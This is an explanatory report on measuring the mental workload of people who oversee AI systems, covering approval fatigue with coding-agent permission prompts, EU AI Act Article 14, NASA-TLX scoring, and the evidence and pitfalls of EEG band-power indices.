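# Measuring the Mental Workload of People Who Oversee AI: EEG Spectral Power and NASA-TLX

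## What are mental workload, EEG power and NASA-TLX, and why measure them in people who oversee AI?

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have measured it for decades in pilots, air traffic controllers and drivers, usually to find out whether a cockpit or control room demands too much of the person in it. Some now measure it in people who oversee AI systems by monitoring, checking, approving or overriding what the systems do or produce. Two instruments are common in this work. Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages on the scalp, and researchers try to infer workload from the signal's strength within certain frequency ranges, called spectral power or band power. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire with six ratings that people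 usually fill in after a task.

Neither EEG power nor NASA-TLX is based on a settled standard for mental workload. *Human Mental Workload* (Longo, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) surveyed several hundred publications and found no universally accepted definition of mental workload. *A Survey on Measuring Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Karolus and colleagues, 2023) found no gold standard for measuring it, although most researchers in human-computer interaction use NASA-TLX.

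Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows why such a measure would be useful. The agent writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer, and its older default mode showed a permission prompt before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most prompts probably concern harmless routine commands, so a high approval rate is partly to be expected. A test by the software vendor Hyrax, which included dangerous commands among the prompts, is more worrying. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their catch rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty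 or more prompts.

A catch rate alone can't establish that the decline is due to approval fatigue, which is how Hyrax interprets it. The testers may have had more prompts than they could read, had so few surprises that they stopped reading, or read every prompt and failed to see the danger. The job's designer would respond to these problems, respectively, by slowing the prompts down, making them rarer and more interesting, or explaining the commands better. A workload measure should at least help the designer tell an overloaded overseer from one who has stopped paying attention.

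### Demand, workload, effort and performance

Suppose a developer works with such an agent for an hour and gets sixty permission prompts, three of them for commands that would do damage. The task demand is what the situation requires of anyone in her position, and it depends on the number of prompts, the time available and how hard the dangerous commands are to spot. Her mental workload also depends on her. O'Donnell and Eggemeier, in *Workload Assessment Methodology*, a handbook chapter from the 1980s, define workload as the portion of a person's limited capacity that a task requires. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, the 1988 chapter that introduced the questionnaire, define it as the cost to the person of reaching a particular level of performance. Effort is how much capacity she puts in, which is partly up to her. Performance is the result, here the number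 of dangerous commands she stops.

The four often change together, but any of them can change while another stays the same. The table compares some variations with an ordinary session in which she catches all three dangerous commands.

| What changes | Demand | Workload | Effort | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A more experienced colleague answers the same prompts | same | lower | lower | same |
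| Eighty prompts arrive in the hour, and she works harder to keep up | higher | higher | higher | same |
| She has slept badly and tries no harder than usual | same | higher | same | same, or a little worse |
| Her team's list of dangerous commands has a mistake in it, and she reads as carefully as ever | same | same | same | worse |
| She stops reading and clicks "approve" | same | lower | lower | worse |

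If she still catches everything when eighty prompts arrive, an error count doesn't show that her workload has risen. This is the usual argument for measuring workload separately from performance. O'Donnell and Eggemeier divide the relation between the two into three regions. At low to moderate workload, people have spare capacity, so they can work harder and performance stays adequate. At higher workload, they can no longer compensate, and performance falls as workload rises. At extreme workload, performance collapses. In the first region, performance figures can't show how close someone is to the second, and O'Donnell and Eggemeier recommend using ratings, physiological recordings, or a second task that uses up the spare capacity.

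The developer who stops reading doesn't fit this scheme, which assumes that performance is adequate whenever workload is low. Her case also shows how the definitions differ. Her workload is unchanged if the term means what the task *requires*, since reading sixty prompts properly takes as much as it ever did, but it has dropped if the term means what the task *takes up*. The second sense is the one that matters for interpreting EEG and questionnaires, which can at best register the capacity she uses and the load she feels. Hart and Staveland's definition fits her fairly well, because she has settled for a lower level of performance that demands less of her. They also point out that people who find a workload excessive may drop parts of the task or lower their standard. A designer who measured only late in the session might therefore find a relaxed developer and miss the overload that made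 her give up.

Conversely, Hart (2006) notes in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* that a vigilance task, in which someone watches for rare events, can look undemanding but still produce extremely high workload because it is boring.

### What an EEG records

An EEG cap holds electrodes against the scalp, and an amplifier records the voltage between each electrode and a reference point, typically hundreds of times a second. The voltages are mostly tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt). The brain contributes part of this signal when many neighbouring nerve cells in the cortex receive input at about the same time and their small electrical currents add up to a voltage that can be detected at the scalp. A single cell's signal is far too weak to detect, and the skull spreads the combined signal, so each electrode records a mixture from a wide area of cortex. Blinks, eye movements,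 and jaw and neck muscles also produce voltages, often larger than those from the brain.

The raw EEG recording is an irregular wavy line. The Fourier transform, a standard mathematical method, splits any stretch of it into regular waves of different frequencies, each with its own amplitude. A wave's power is proportional to the square of its amplitude, and band power is the total power of all the waves within a range of frequencies. Workload studies mostly use theta (about 4–8 cycles per second), alpha (about 8–12) and beta (about 13–30), though the exact limits vary between studies. For example, a pure alpha wave of 10 cycles per second that swings 10 microvolts to either side of zero has a power of 10²/2 = 50 microvolts squared. A wave with half that swing has a quarter of the power, 12.5 microvolts squared.

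That number is the average strength of a rhythm at one place on the head over a window of perhaps a few seconds. To use it to measure the developer's workload, a researcher needs evidence that this rhythm at this place changes when workload changes. Researchers usually expect theta at the front of the head to rise and alpha at the back to fall as a task gets harder, and many studies combine them into a theta/alpha ratio. Researchers can also extract event-related potentials from the same recording. These are average responses in the moments after a repeated event, such as a tone, and results about them don't automatically apply to band power.

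### NASA-TLX and its two scores

NASA's manual for the computerised version of NASA-TLX dates from the 1980s and describes a three-year research effort with more than forty laboratory, simulator and in-flight experiments. The developers cut an earlier questionnaire from nine scales to six, partly because nine were too many to use in a working cockpit. They dropped the fatigue scale because they found fatigue irrelevant to workload, which matters to anyone who hopes to measure approval fatigue with NASA-TLX.

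The person rates each of the six scales by marking a line divided into twenty equal steps, and the program converts the mark to a number from 0 to 100. Five of the lines run from low to high, but the Performance line runs from good to poor, so a high number there means the person thinks they did badly. According to the manual, this order has confused some people.

The weights come from a separate step. Six scales make fifteen possible pairs, and for each pair the person chooses the one that contributed more to the workload of this particular task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. Here is how the developer might fill it in after her hour of sixty prompts:

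| Scale | What she judges | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure she felt from the pace | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance | How successful she was, and how satisfied with it | 30 | 3 | 90 |
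| Effort | How hard she had to work to perform at that level | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed and discouraged she felt, as against content and relaxed | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 300 | 15 | 940 |

There are two ways to turn this into one number:

- Raw TLX = sum of the ratings / 6 = 300 / 6 = 50
- Weighted TLX = sum of (weight × rating) / 15 = 940 / 15 ≈ 62.7

The weighted score is higher because her choices removed physical demand, which she rated at 10, and gave a third of the total weight to time pressure. Many researchers skip the paired choices and use the unweighted score, known as raw TLX. Hart called this the most common modification of the questionnaire in 2006, and *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), a paper on its use in visualisation research, still describes it that way. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two scores. Raw TLX was more sensitive in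 some, less sensitive in others, and equally sensitive in others again. Stating which score was used matters more than the choice between them, since the same answers here gave a raw score of 50 and a weighted score of 62.7.

If she stops reading, she might rate mental demand 15, physical demand 10, temporal demand 20, effort 10 and frustration 35, and leave performance at 30 because nobody has told her about the commands she let through. Her raw TLX score would be 120 / 6 = 20, which would suggest a comfortable hour. Her performance rating doesn't show whether she did well, because it records only her own opinion. There is also no accepted cut-off above which a score means overload. Hart looked for such a "redline" and thought the field was a long way from one that would work across tasks.

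### Three forms of oversight

So far the developer has approved outputs one at a time, but other overseers do quite different work. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish forms of oversight by asking what would happen if the human did nothing.

Some people who oversee AI must approve an action before the system can take it, as with permission prompts and other mandatory approvals, even routine ones. Others can stop or change what a system does while it carries on by default, such as someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars from a control room. A person may also review outputs from logs or weekly samples after they have taken effect, in which case any correction applies to the system's future behaviour. Baum and Laux add the setting of limits in advance, which involves no stream of outputs to watch and so little moment-to-moment workload to measure. They would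 not count approval as human oversight in the legal sense, since an approver is part of the process that makes the decision. Workload studies rarely draw the line so strictly, and this report includes approval because so many people do it.

These forms of oversight create different workloads. With a gate, the system largely sets the pace, and too many items can overload the approver. Each item has a clear start and end, so a researcher can divide the EEG recording at those points. Monitoring may involve an hour in which nothing happens and ten seconds of alarm, and a single questionnaire at the end doesn't separate the two.

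*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a rare field study of the third form. The researchers spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course, who each reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the job mostly tolerable, a category that includes task load. They disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and colleagues, and never seeing whether their corrections made any difference. Eight people are too few for statistical tests, and five conversations a week is a light quota. Still, a designer who looked only for overload among these tutors would probably have found little of it and missed what actually bothered them.

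People also move from one form of oversight to another. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Anthropic has since made a mode with automatic screening the default on several plans. Findings about people who approve every command may soon apply to fewer people.

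### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Coding agents are not listed as a high-risk category of their own. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For most remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026.

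Article 14 names no workload measure and does not mention workload, fatigue or boredom. Its most closely related clause is the one on automation bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. For some of those products, the Commission may limit the requirement where other EU law protects people equally well.

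Article 14 does not define "effectively", the word that would make workload measures relevant. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce risk. Self-control includes keeping one's attention on the task, which the paper illustrates with a job of watching autonomous vehicles so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Workload measures bear mainly on self-control, and a developer with a moderate workload may still lack the power to stop the system.

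### What makes a workload measure valid

For the developer and her prompts, a valid measure has to meet several requirements, and a measure can pass some and fail others.

Sensitivity means that the reading changes when workload changes. If eighty prompts an hour load her more than sixty, the reading should differ between them. Selectivity means that the reading stays the same when only something other than workload changes, such as how much she talks, how much she moves her eyes, or her mood. A measure can easily be sensitive without being selective, and then a difference between two conditions may come from a confound, something else that differed between them. Reliability means that two sessions alike in all relevant respects give about the same reading. Transfer means that a result, or a statistical model trained on one set of recordings, holds for other people, days, tasks and settings.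 An interface designer who relies on a laboratory study of students is assuming that its results transfer.

The remaining requirement, which is specific to oversight, is that the measure be linked to whether the overseer catches errors. This is partly a question of usefulness, because an employer who wants fewer dangerous commands to get through needs to know whether high or low readings go with more misses. A measure could track workload perfectly and still fail to predict misses, since workload and performance can diverge in the ways the table of sessions showed. To test the link, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong, so they often plant known errors.

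O'Donnell and Eggemeier had a somewhat different list: sensitivity, diagnosticity, intrusiveness, ease of implementation, and whether operators accept the method. Diagnosticity is how well a measure shows which capacity a task is using up, such as perception, central processing or the control of movement. They rated questionnaires as poor at this and some physiological measures, such as event-related potentials, as good. NASA's manual also calls the six TLX ratings diagnostic, but in the sense that they point to the source of the load, such as time pressure, not to which mental resource has run short.

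Intrusiveness is the tendency of a measurement to disturb the task. O'Donnell and Eggemeier expected little intrusion from ratings given after the task, and not much from physiological recording. For dull monitoring work, the timing of the ratings needs more care than that suggests, because interrupting an overseer every ten minutes for six ratings gives her an extra task and may well make her more alert.

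## How is a workload score computed from EEG, and does it rise when a task gets harder?

If the developer wore an EEG cap while answering her permission prompts, the amplifier would record a few dozen voltage signals. A researcher would have to convert these into a workload score, and most of the steps leave room for choice. To be useful, the score must first be sensitive to changes in workload. Researchers nearly always test this by making a task harder, on the assumption that more demand means more workload, and checking whether the score changes. Theta power at the front of the head usually does change, on average over a group of people. Results for alpha, beta and the popular formulas that combine the bands are weaker or contradictory.

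### From voltages to band power

The researcher first chooses where on the head to record. Electrode positions have standard names, in which the capital letter stands for a region of the head and "z" for the midline. Fz is on the midline towards the front, Cz is at the top, and Pz is further back, with P3 and P4 to its left and right. Hamann and Carstengerdes (2023), in *Don't think twice, it's all right?*, recorded from 28 positions on participants in a flight simulator but needed only five of them for the indices they compared. They used the average of all the electrodes as the reference point.

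They then filtered the recording to keep only waves between 0.5 and 40 cycles per second. Such a filter removes slow drifts, such as those from sweat, and some of the muscle activity, which is strongest at higher frequencies. Another filter removed interference from mains power at 50 cycles per second.

Blinks need different treatment, because much of their power lies in the same low frequencies as theta. The usual method is independent component analysis, which separates the recorded signals into components that vary as independently of one another as possible. A blink tends to form its own component, strongest just above the eyes, which the researcher can delete before recombining the rest. Bjegojević, Pušica and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks*, first ran an automatic routine that cleans up bursts of unusually high voltage. They then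 deleted between one and seven components per person, 2.5 on average. Some eye and muscle activity generally remains after these steps.

Next, the researcher cuts the cleaned signal into short windows. Bjegojević and colleagues used two-second windows that started one second apart, so each five-and-a-half-minute condition gave them about 330 overlapping windows. The Fourier transform turns each window into a power spectrum, which lists the signal's power at each frequency. A two-second window can only separate frequencies that are at least half a cycle per second apart. Longer windows can separate closer frequencies, but they show less precisely when the power changed. Averaging a band's power over all the windows gives one value for the condition.

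That value is absolute power. It depends partly on things like the thickness of the skull and the make of the headset, so some researchers prefer relative power, which is the band's share of the total at the same electrode. Wong, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction*, computed both:

- Relative theta power = theta power / total power from 0.5 to 45 cycles per second

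If theta power is 4 microvolts squared and total power is 40, relative theta is 10%. If slow waves below the theta band then add 10 to the total, relative theta drops to 8%, although theta power is still 4. Relative power therefore removes one source of irrelevant variation but adds another, because it also changes when power in other bands changes.

The last step before computing an index is baseline correction. People differ a lot in how much theta and alpha they produce, so many researchers record a few minutes of rest, then either subtract the resting value from the task value or divide the task value by it. Suppose one person's theta goes from 3.2 at rest to 4 during the task, and another's goes from 10 to 12. By subtraction the second person changed more (2 against 0.8), but by division the first did (25% against 20%). Alpha also rises when people close their eyes, so a comparison with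 eyes-closed rest will show a drop in alpha even for an easy task. Studies in which the same people do an easy and a hard version of a task don't need a rest recording, because the easy version serves as the baseline.

### Two common indices

Two formulas for combining the band powers into a single index are especially common:

- Theta/alpha ratio = theta power at Fz / alpha power at Pz
- Engagement index = beta / (alpha + theta), with each band averaged over Cz, Pz, P3 and P4

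Hamann and Carstengerdes trace the theta/alpha ratio to a 2001 study by Smith and colleagues. Some papers call the ratio the "task load index", although it is unrelated to the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Smith and colleagues tried several combinations of theta and alpha at different electrodes, picked the best one for each participant, and advised others to do the same. Later researchers have mostly used the formula without tailoring it to each participant.

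The engagement index comes from a 1995 study by Pope and colleagues, who wanted a signal for switching automation on and off. While the index was high, the operator was presumably alert and the system could take over more of the work. When the index fell, the system would return tasks to the operator. The designer of an oversight job might want something similar. But the study had six participants, and Pope and colleagues favoured the index that responded best among several candidates. An index chosen this way from so few people will probably perform worse in the next study.

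Both formulas have a problem that simple arithmetic shows. The theta/alpha ratio should go up with workload, but several quite different changes can produce the same ratio, and some real changes leave it where it was:

| What happens | Theta | Alpha | Theta/alpha ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Alpha alone falls | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Theta alone rises | 6.4 | 8 | 0.8 |
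| Both rise by half | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Alpha nearly vanishes | 4 | 0.1 | 40 |

Someone who sees only that the ratio rose from 0.5 to 0.8 can't tell whether theta changed. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) describes a study in which higher load lowered alpha without changing theta while people memorised material, and raised theta without changing alpha while they recognised it. The ratio would have risen in both tasks. *Using theta and alpha band power to assess cognitive workload* (Puma, Matton and colleagues, 2017) found that theta and alpha both rose as people went from one subtask to three. If the two rise in proportion, as in the fourth row, the ratio stays the same however hard people are working.

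Real recordings can resemble the last row. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From signal to construct evidence*, recorded forty pilots in a light aircraft with consumer headbands, and alpha was sometimes close to zero. Their largest theta/alpha ratio was 156 times the median. The ratio seemed to be related to the pilots' ratings of their own situation awareness, with a coefficient of 0.18, but leaving out a single pilot raised it to 2.56. The researchers withdrew the claim and recommend that anyone using such a ratio in the field either transform it to prevent extreme values or set a rule for outliers beforehand.

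The engagement index divides beta by the sum of alpha and theta, which is awkward for a measure of workload because theta is expected to rise when a task gets harder. If beta is 3, alpha is 8 and theta is 4, the index is 3 / 12 = 0.25. If a harder task produces the textbook response, with theta rising to 6 and alpha falling to 6, the two changes cancel and the index stays at 0.25 unless beta changes. Pope and colleagues designed the index to track alertness, and other researchers later adopted it as a measure of task demand.

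### How a trained classifier differs

An index uses a formula the researcher chose before looking at the data, while a classifier is a statistical model whose formula is learned from the data. The researcher gives the classifier many recordings, each labeled with a workload level such as "low" or "high", and a training procedure finds the weights for theta, alpha and dozens of other features that best reproduce the labels. The trained model then assigns a label, often with a probability, to a new recording. Smith and colleagues' original procedure fell between the two, since it kept the general form of the ratio but fitted the details to each person.

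Such a model depends on its labels. Wong and colleagues took theirs from NASA-TLX ratings in public datasets and split each dataset at the 33rd and 67th percentiles, so "high" means the top third of the ratings in that dataset, whatever the task was. A model trained this way learns to predict people's questionnaire answers. Raufi and Longo (2022), in *An Evaluation of the EEG Alpha-to-Theta and Theta-to-Alpha Band Ratios*, trained classifiers on 48 people who first rested and then took a demanding multitasking test, with the participants' own workload ratings as labels. The classifiers were highly accurate. But resting and multitasking differ in many ways, and a model can tell them apart without being able to distinguish a workload of sixty prompts an hour from one of eighty.

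The accuracy figures also depend on how the data are split. Neighbouring windows from one session look much alike, so if an analyst shuffles all the windows before dividing them into training and test sets, the test set will be full of near-copies of the training data. In their systematic review, *Mental workload assessment using deep learning models from EEG Signals*, Kingphai and Moshfeghi found that this practice inflates accuracy, and they recommend holding out whole sessions or keeping the windows in time order. Some models have performed well under fairly demanding conditions. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (2025) cites one based on frontal theta and parietal alpha that followed air traffic controllers' workload in real time during realistic simulations, though it may need frequent recalibration.

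### Choices that can change the result

Two competent analysts can apply the same index to the same EEG recording and disagree about whether workload rose, because each has to choose the reference, filter limits, window length, electrodes, baseline, and exact limits of each frequency band. They also have to decide how strictly to remove eye and muscle activity, whether to use absolute or relative power, whether to take logarithms, and how to handle outliers.

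The choice of band limits can change the result considerably. Hamann and Carstengerdes list eleven earlier studies of the theta/alpha ratio, which together use three different theta bands and five different alpha bands. They computed the ratio twice on their own data, once with theta at 6–7 cycles per second, as in the 2001 study, and once with the more common 4–8. The ratio separated four of the six pairs of difficulty levels with the narrow band and two with the wide band.

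Electrode choice can reverse the direction of an effect. In *Multisubject “Learning” for Mental Workload Classification* (2017), theta rose with workload at Fz and fell at Cz, only a few centimetres behind it. Beta fell at all the midline electrodes, which the paper suggests may be related to hand movements. *I think, therefore I hit* (2026) found an effect of difficulty on theta at Fz but no significant one at F3, a little to the left. A study that averages over a large frontal area could easily miss a change at the midline.

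A workload score based on the ratio of theta to alpha power also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after dividing. Suppose theta power is 4 in two successive windows, and alpha power is 8 in the first and 1 in the second. The ratios are 0.5 and 4, which average 2.25. If the analyst averages the powers first and then divides, the result is 4 / 4.5, or about 0.9. Neither method is wrong, but papers do not always make clear which one the analyst used.

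The choice of band limits and electrodes matters much less if analysts fix it before seeing the data. If they try several options and report the one that gives a significant result, the p-value greatly understates how easily that result could arise by chance. A reader of a study on AI oversight should look for band limits and electrodes that the researchers took from earlier work or registered in advance.

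### What the pooled studies found

Chikhi and colleagues (2022), in *EEG measures of cognitive workload*, ran a meta-analysis for each band, using a total of 45 effect sizes from 24 studies with 723 participants. They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the averages under high and low workload divided by a standard deviation and adjusted slightly for small samples.

| Band | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
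| --- | --- | --- |
| Theta | 0.68 | 0.41 to 0.95 |
| Alpha | −0.25 | −0.45 to −0.04 (probably; see below) |
| Beta | 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.79 |

The abstract gives the upper limit for alpha as 0.04 but reports the effect as significant. Both can't be right, because an interval from −0.45 to 0.04 includes zero. A missing minus sign is by far the most likely explanation. Such intervals are normally symmetrical around the estimate, so one that extends 0.20 below −0.25 should extend about 0.20 above it, to around −0.05. If the limit is −0.04, the alpha effect is barely significant.

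Theta clearly has the strongest effect of the three bands, and Chikhi and colleagues call frontal theta the best index. They also report that results varied between studies and that publication bias was possible. If studies that found no effect tended to go unpublished, the true averages are smaller than the reported ones. The 45 effect sizes are also split across the three bands, so each band's estimate is based on only some of them.

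Newer syntheses haven't replaced these numbers. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (2026) still relies on the figure of 0.68 and ranks frontal theta above alpha and beta. It calls alpha weaker and more variable, and beta is hard to interpret because so many processes affect it. *Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring* (2026), which covers fatigue and stress as well as workload, found that alpha generally rose under high workload but fell in some studies. Halkiopoulos, Gkintoni and Boutsinas (2026), in *Mapping the Digital Mind*, did pool new effect sizes. These were large, at 0.89 for frontal theta in tasks that require people to hold back a response and −0.70 for the drop in alpha when people engage with a task. But they come from short laboratory tasks that isolate one mental operation,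 not from varying the difficulty of somebody's work. The analysis also found almost no variation between studies with very different methods, a result that Halkiopoulos and colleagues treat with caution.

Effects in individual studies can be far below the pooled figure. *Effects of Mental Workload Manipulation on Electroencephalography Spectrum Oscillation and Microstates* (2025) compared low and high workload in a multitasking environment and found an effect of 0.20 for theta and 0.19 for beta. Alpha was *higher* under high workload at three electrodes.

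An older review, *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (Tao, Tan and colleagues, 2019), simply counted how often each measure changed significantly with workload across 91 studies, 26 of which used EEG. Theta changed significantly in 75% of the studies that examined it, alpha in 59% and beta in 58%. The order is similar to the one in the meta-analysis, which is mildly reassuring. Tao and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the percentages because the studies varied so much.

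A stronger reason not to rely on these shares is that significance depends on sample size as well as effect size, and the median sample in the review was 16. If workload really raises theta by 0.68 standard deviations of the individual changes, a study that compares 16 people with themselves would reach significance only about 72% of the time. The theta share of 75% is therefore roughly what one would expect if theta responded in every study, and the remaining quarter are no evidence that it sometimes fails to respond. For a true effect of 0.25, the same study would reach significance about 15% of the time. The alpha share of 59% is far above that, and the count can't show why. It might be due to selective publication, to tasks in which alpha responds much more strongly, or to effects in both directions, since the criterion was any significant change and not only a fall.

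### What an effect of 0.68 means for one person

If people's theta readings in an easy task and a hard task form two bell curves of the same width, g = 0.68 means that the average is about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher in the hard task. The curves overlap by about 73%. Three-quarters of the hard-task readings are above the easy-task average, compared with half of the easy-task readings.

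A researcher who used one theta reading to guess whether a session was easy or hard, for a developer she had never recorded before, would be right 63% of the time (confidence interval 58% to 68%), compared with 50% by chance. Beta would give 60% and alpha 55%. These figures assume equal numbers of easy and hard sessions and the best possible cut-off, which is halfway between the two averages.

She can do better if she has an earlier recording of the same developer in an easy session, because much of the spread in the curves comes from stable differences between people. The improvement depends on how stable those differences are. If g is measured against the spread between people, and readings from the easy and hard tasks correlate at 0.8, then about 86% of people will have more theta in the hard task than in the easy one. If g is measured against the spread of individual changes instead,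 the figure is 75%. So between one person in seven and one in four would show no rise. A personal baseline helps, but on these figures a single comparison isn't dependable enough to decide that a particular developer is overloaded.

The 2025 multitasking study shows the same gap between groups and individuals. Its theta effect was highly significant (p < 0.001), so the average very probably moved. But an effect of 0.20 means that the two curves overlap by 92%, and the shift is far too small to classify anyone by. Tao and colleagues also object that most of the studies they reviewed reported only group results, so nobody knows how much the link between a measure and workload varies from person to person.

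### Do the indices do better than theta alone?

Researchers build an index because they expect it to respond more strongly than a single band. Hamann and Carstengerdes tested this with 35 university students in an Airbus A321 cockpit simulator. None had flying experience, so the autopilot did most of the flying. They watched the altitude, corrected any deviation of more than 40 feet, and entered compass headings they heard over the audio.

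An n-back task, a standard way of loading working memory, set the difficulty of entering the headings. In the easiest version (0-back), the students entered each heading immediately. In the 1-back version they entered the previous heading while remembering the new one, and in the 2-back and 3-back versions they entered the heading from two or three steps earlier. Each student did every level twice, in blocks of a little over three minutes, and the session lasted at most 45 minutes to limit fatigue.

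The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, the share of variation associated with task difficulty after removing stable differences between people. The last column shows how many of the six pairs of difficulty levels each measure separated.

| Measure | Effect of difficulty (partial eta squared) | Pairs separated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theta at Fz | 0.41 | 5 of 6 |
| Theta/alpha ratio, theta 6–7 | 0.32 | 4 of 6 |
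| Theta/alpha ratio, theta 4–8 | 0.18 | 2 of 6 |
| Alpha at Pz | not significant | 0 of 6 |
| Beta at Pz | not significant | 0 of 6 |
| Engagement index | not significant | 0 of 6 |

Theta alone did better than every index, which makes sense given the row for alpha. If alpha doesn't respond to difficulty, dividing by it only adds alpha's random variation to the result. In a task where alpha does respond, the ratio might do better than theta alone, and Hamann and Carstengerdes cite some studies in which it did. They also cite a series of simulated air traffic control experiments in which the ratio fell as demand rose. In a second experiment of their own, 31 students did the 1-back version for 90 minutes, and the ratio rose slightly although the difficulty never changed.

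Bjegojević and colleagues tested the engagement index again in a different kind of task. Sixty people, mostly postgraduate students, worked on a NASA multitasking simulation, and the analysis included 57 of them. Their main job was to click on one of four moving scales whenever a marker appeared beside it. They did only this in the first condition and again in the last. The conditions in between added radio messages, fuel tank management, or both. Half the participants did these conditions in order of increasing demand and half in decreasing order. The manipulation clearly worked, because reaction times rose strongly as tasks were added.

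The engagement index varied between conditions (partial eta squared 0.083), but the only significant differences were between the final repeat and two earlier conditions, one of which was the identical task at the start. The index did not separate the easiest condition, a single task, from the hardest, all three tasks together. Bjegojević and colleagues conclude that the index is sensitive to attentional demand, which seems generous given that pattern. It is responding to something else, perhaps time or practice. The simpler ratio of beta to alpha did somewhat better (0.102), with significant differences between successive conditions among the first four. The theta/alpha ratio (0.090) separated only the hardest condition from the two easiest.

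Participants also rated difficulty from 1 to 10 in answer to a single spoken question. Their ratings had an effect size of 0.679 and distinguished all the conditions, which the 24-channel EEG mostly did not. Part of this advantage may simply reflect that participants could see how many tasks they had, so they had little need to judge their own workload to rate three tasks as harder than one.

*I think, therefore I hit* found that the engagement index fell as an n-back task got harder, a worse result for the index than no change. Theta at Fz and the theta/alpha ratio rose with difficulty, as expected. The index fell because beta, its numerator, decreased while theta, in its denominator, increased. Anyone using the index as a workload score would have concluded that the harder versions were easier. Together with the cockpit simulator and multitasking simulation results, this leaves little reason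 to use the engagement index to measure how much a task demands.

### How fine a difference can EEG detect?

Most of these experiments compare conditions that differ greatly in difficulty, such as remembering nothing and remembering three headings while watching an altimeter. An employer who wants to know whether a new interface makes approvals slightly easier would need to detect a much smaller difference.

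In the cockpit simulator, even theta did not distinguish the 0-back version from the 1-back, and the theta/alpha ratio also did not distinguish the 2-back from the 3-back. These were averages over 35 people, with more than six minutes of recording per person at each level. In *I think, therefore I hit*, the effects were clearest between the 1-back version and the two harder ones. From the easiest level to the hardest, theta at Fz averaged 2.36, 2.39 and 2.38 in the first run, and 2.36, 2.43 and 2.39 in the second. The overall effect was significant, but in both runs theta was slightly higher at the middle level than at the hardest. The largest difference between levels within a run was 0.07, while the standard deviation across people was about 0.44. NASA-TLX ratings increased with difficulty in the same task.

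Puma and colleagues found that theta and alpha power stopped rising at the point where performance dropped. If that holds generally, band power could rise with effort while someone can still cope, then level off just as she becomes overloaded, which is when a supervisor would most want a warning.

An EEG study of permission prompts therefore has a fair chance of detecting a large change in demand if it records frontal theta in a few dozen developers and compares each developer's readings at different levels of demand. It is doubtful that the study could detect an increase from sixty prompts an hour to eighty. One extra heading to remember was sometimes too small a change to detect, and nobody knows how the two increases compare. A theta reading from one developer on one afternoon would be weak evidence even about a large change.

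## What besides workload changes EEG power?

If the developer's frontal theta is higher at four in the afternoon, with eighty prompts an hour, than at ten in the morning, with sixty, the extra prompts may be the reason. But she has also been working for six more hours, her eyes have moved more, and perhaps she slept badly. EEG power doesn't distinguish well between these causes. In *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, Nilsson, Bärgman and colleagues (2022) note that every physiological measure they know of correlates with more than one mental state. They list added mental demand, long periods of work and sleepiness as causes of higher theta, and surprising events as a cause of brief theta bursts.

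### Fatigue and time on task

Tiredness is probably the most serious confound for theta, because it raises theta, as workload does, and apparently by more. *The influence of mental fatigue on brain activity* (Tran, Craig and colleagues, 2020) pooled 21 studies of healthy adults doing mentally tiring tasks. Theta rose by g = 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.60) and alpha by 0.85 (0.47 to 1.43), with smaller changes in beta. The pooled effect of workload on theta was only 0.68, though that figure comes from a different set of studies, so the comparison is rough. High theta late in a shift could reflect tiredness rather than harder work.

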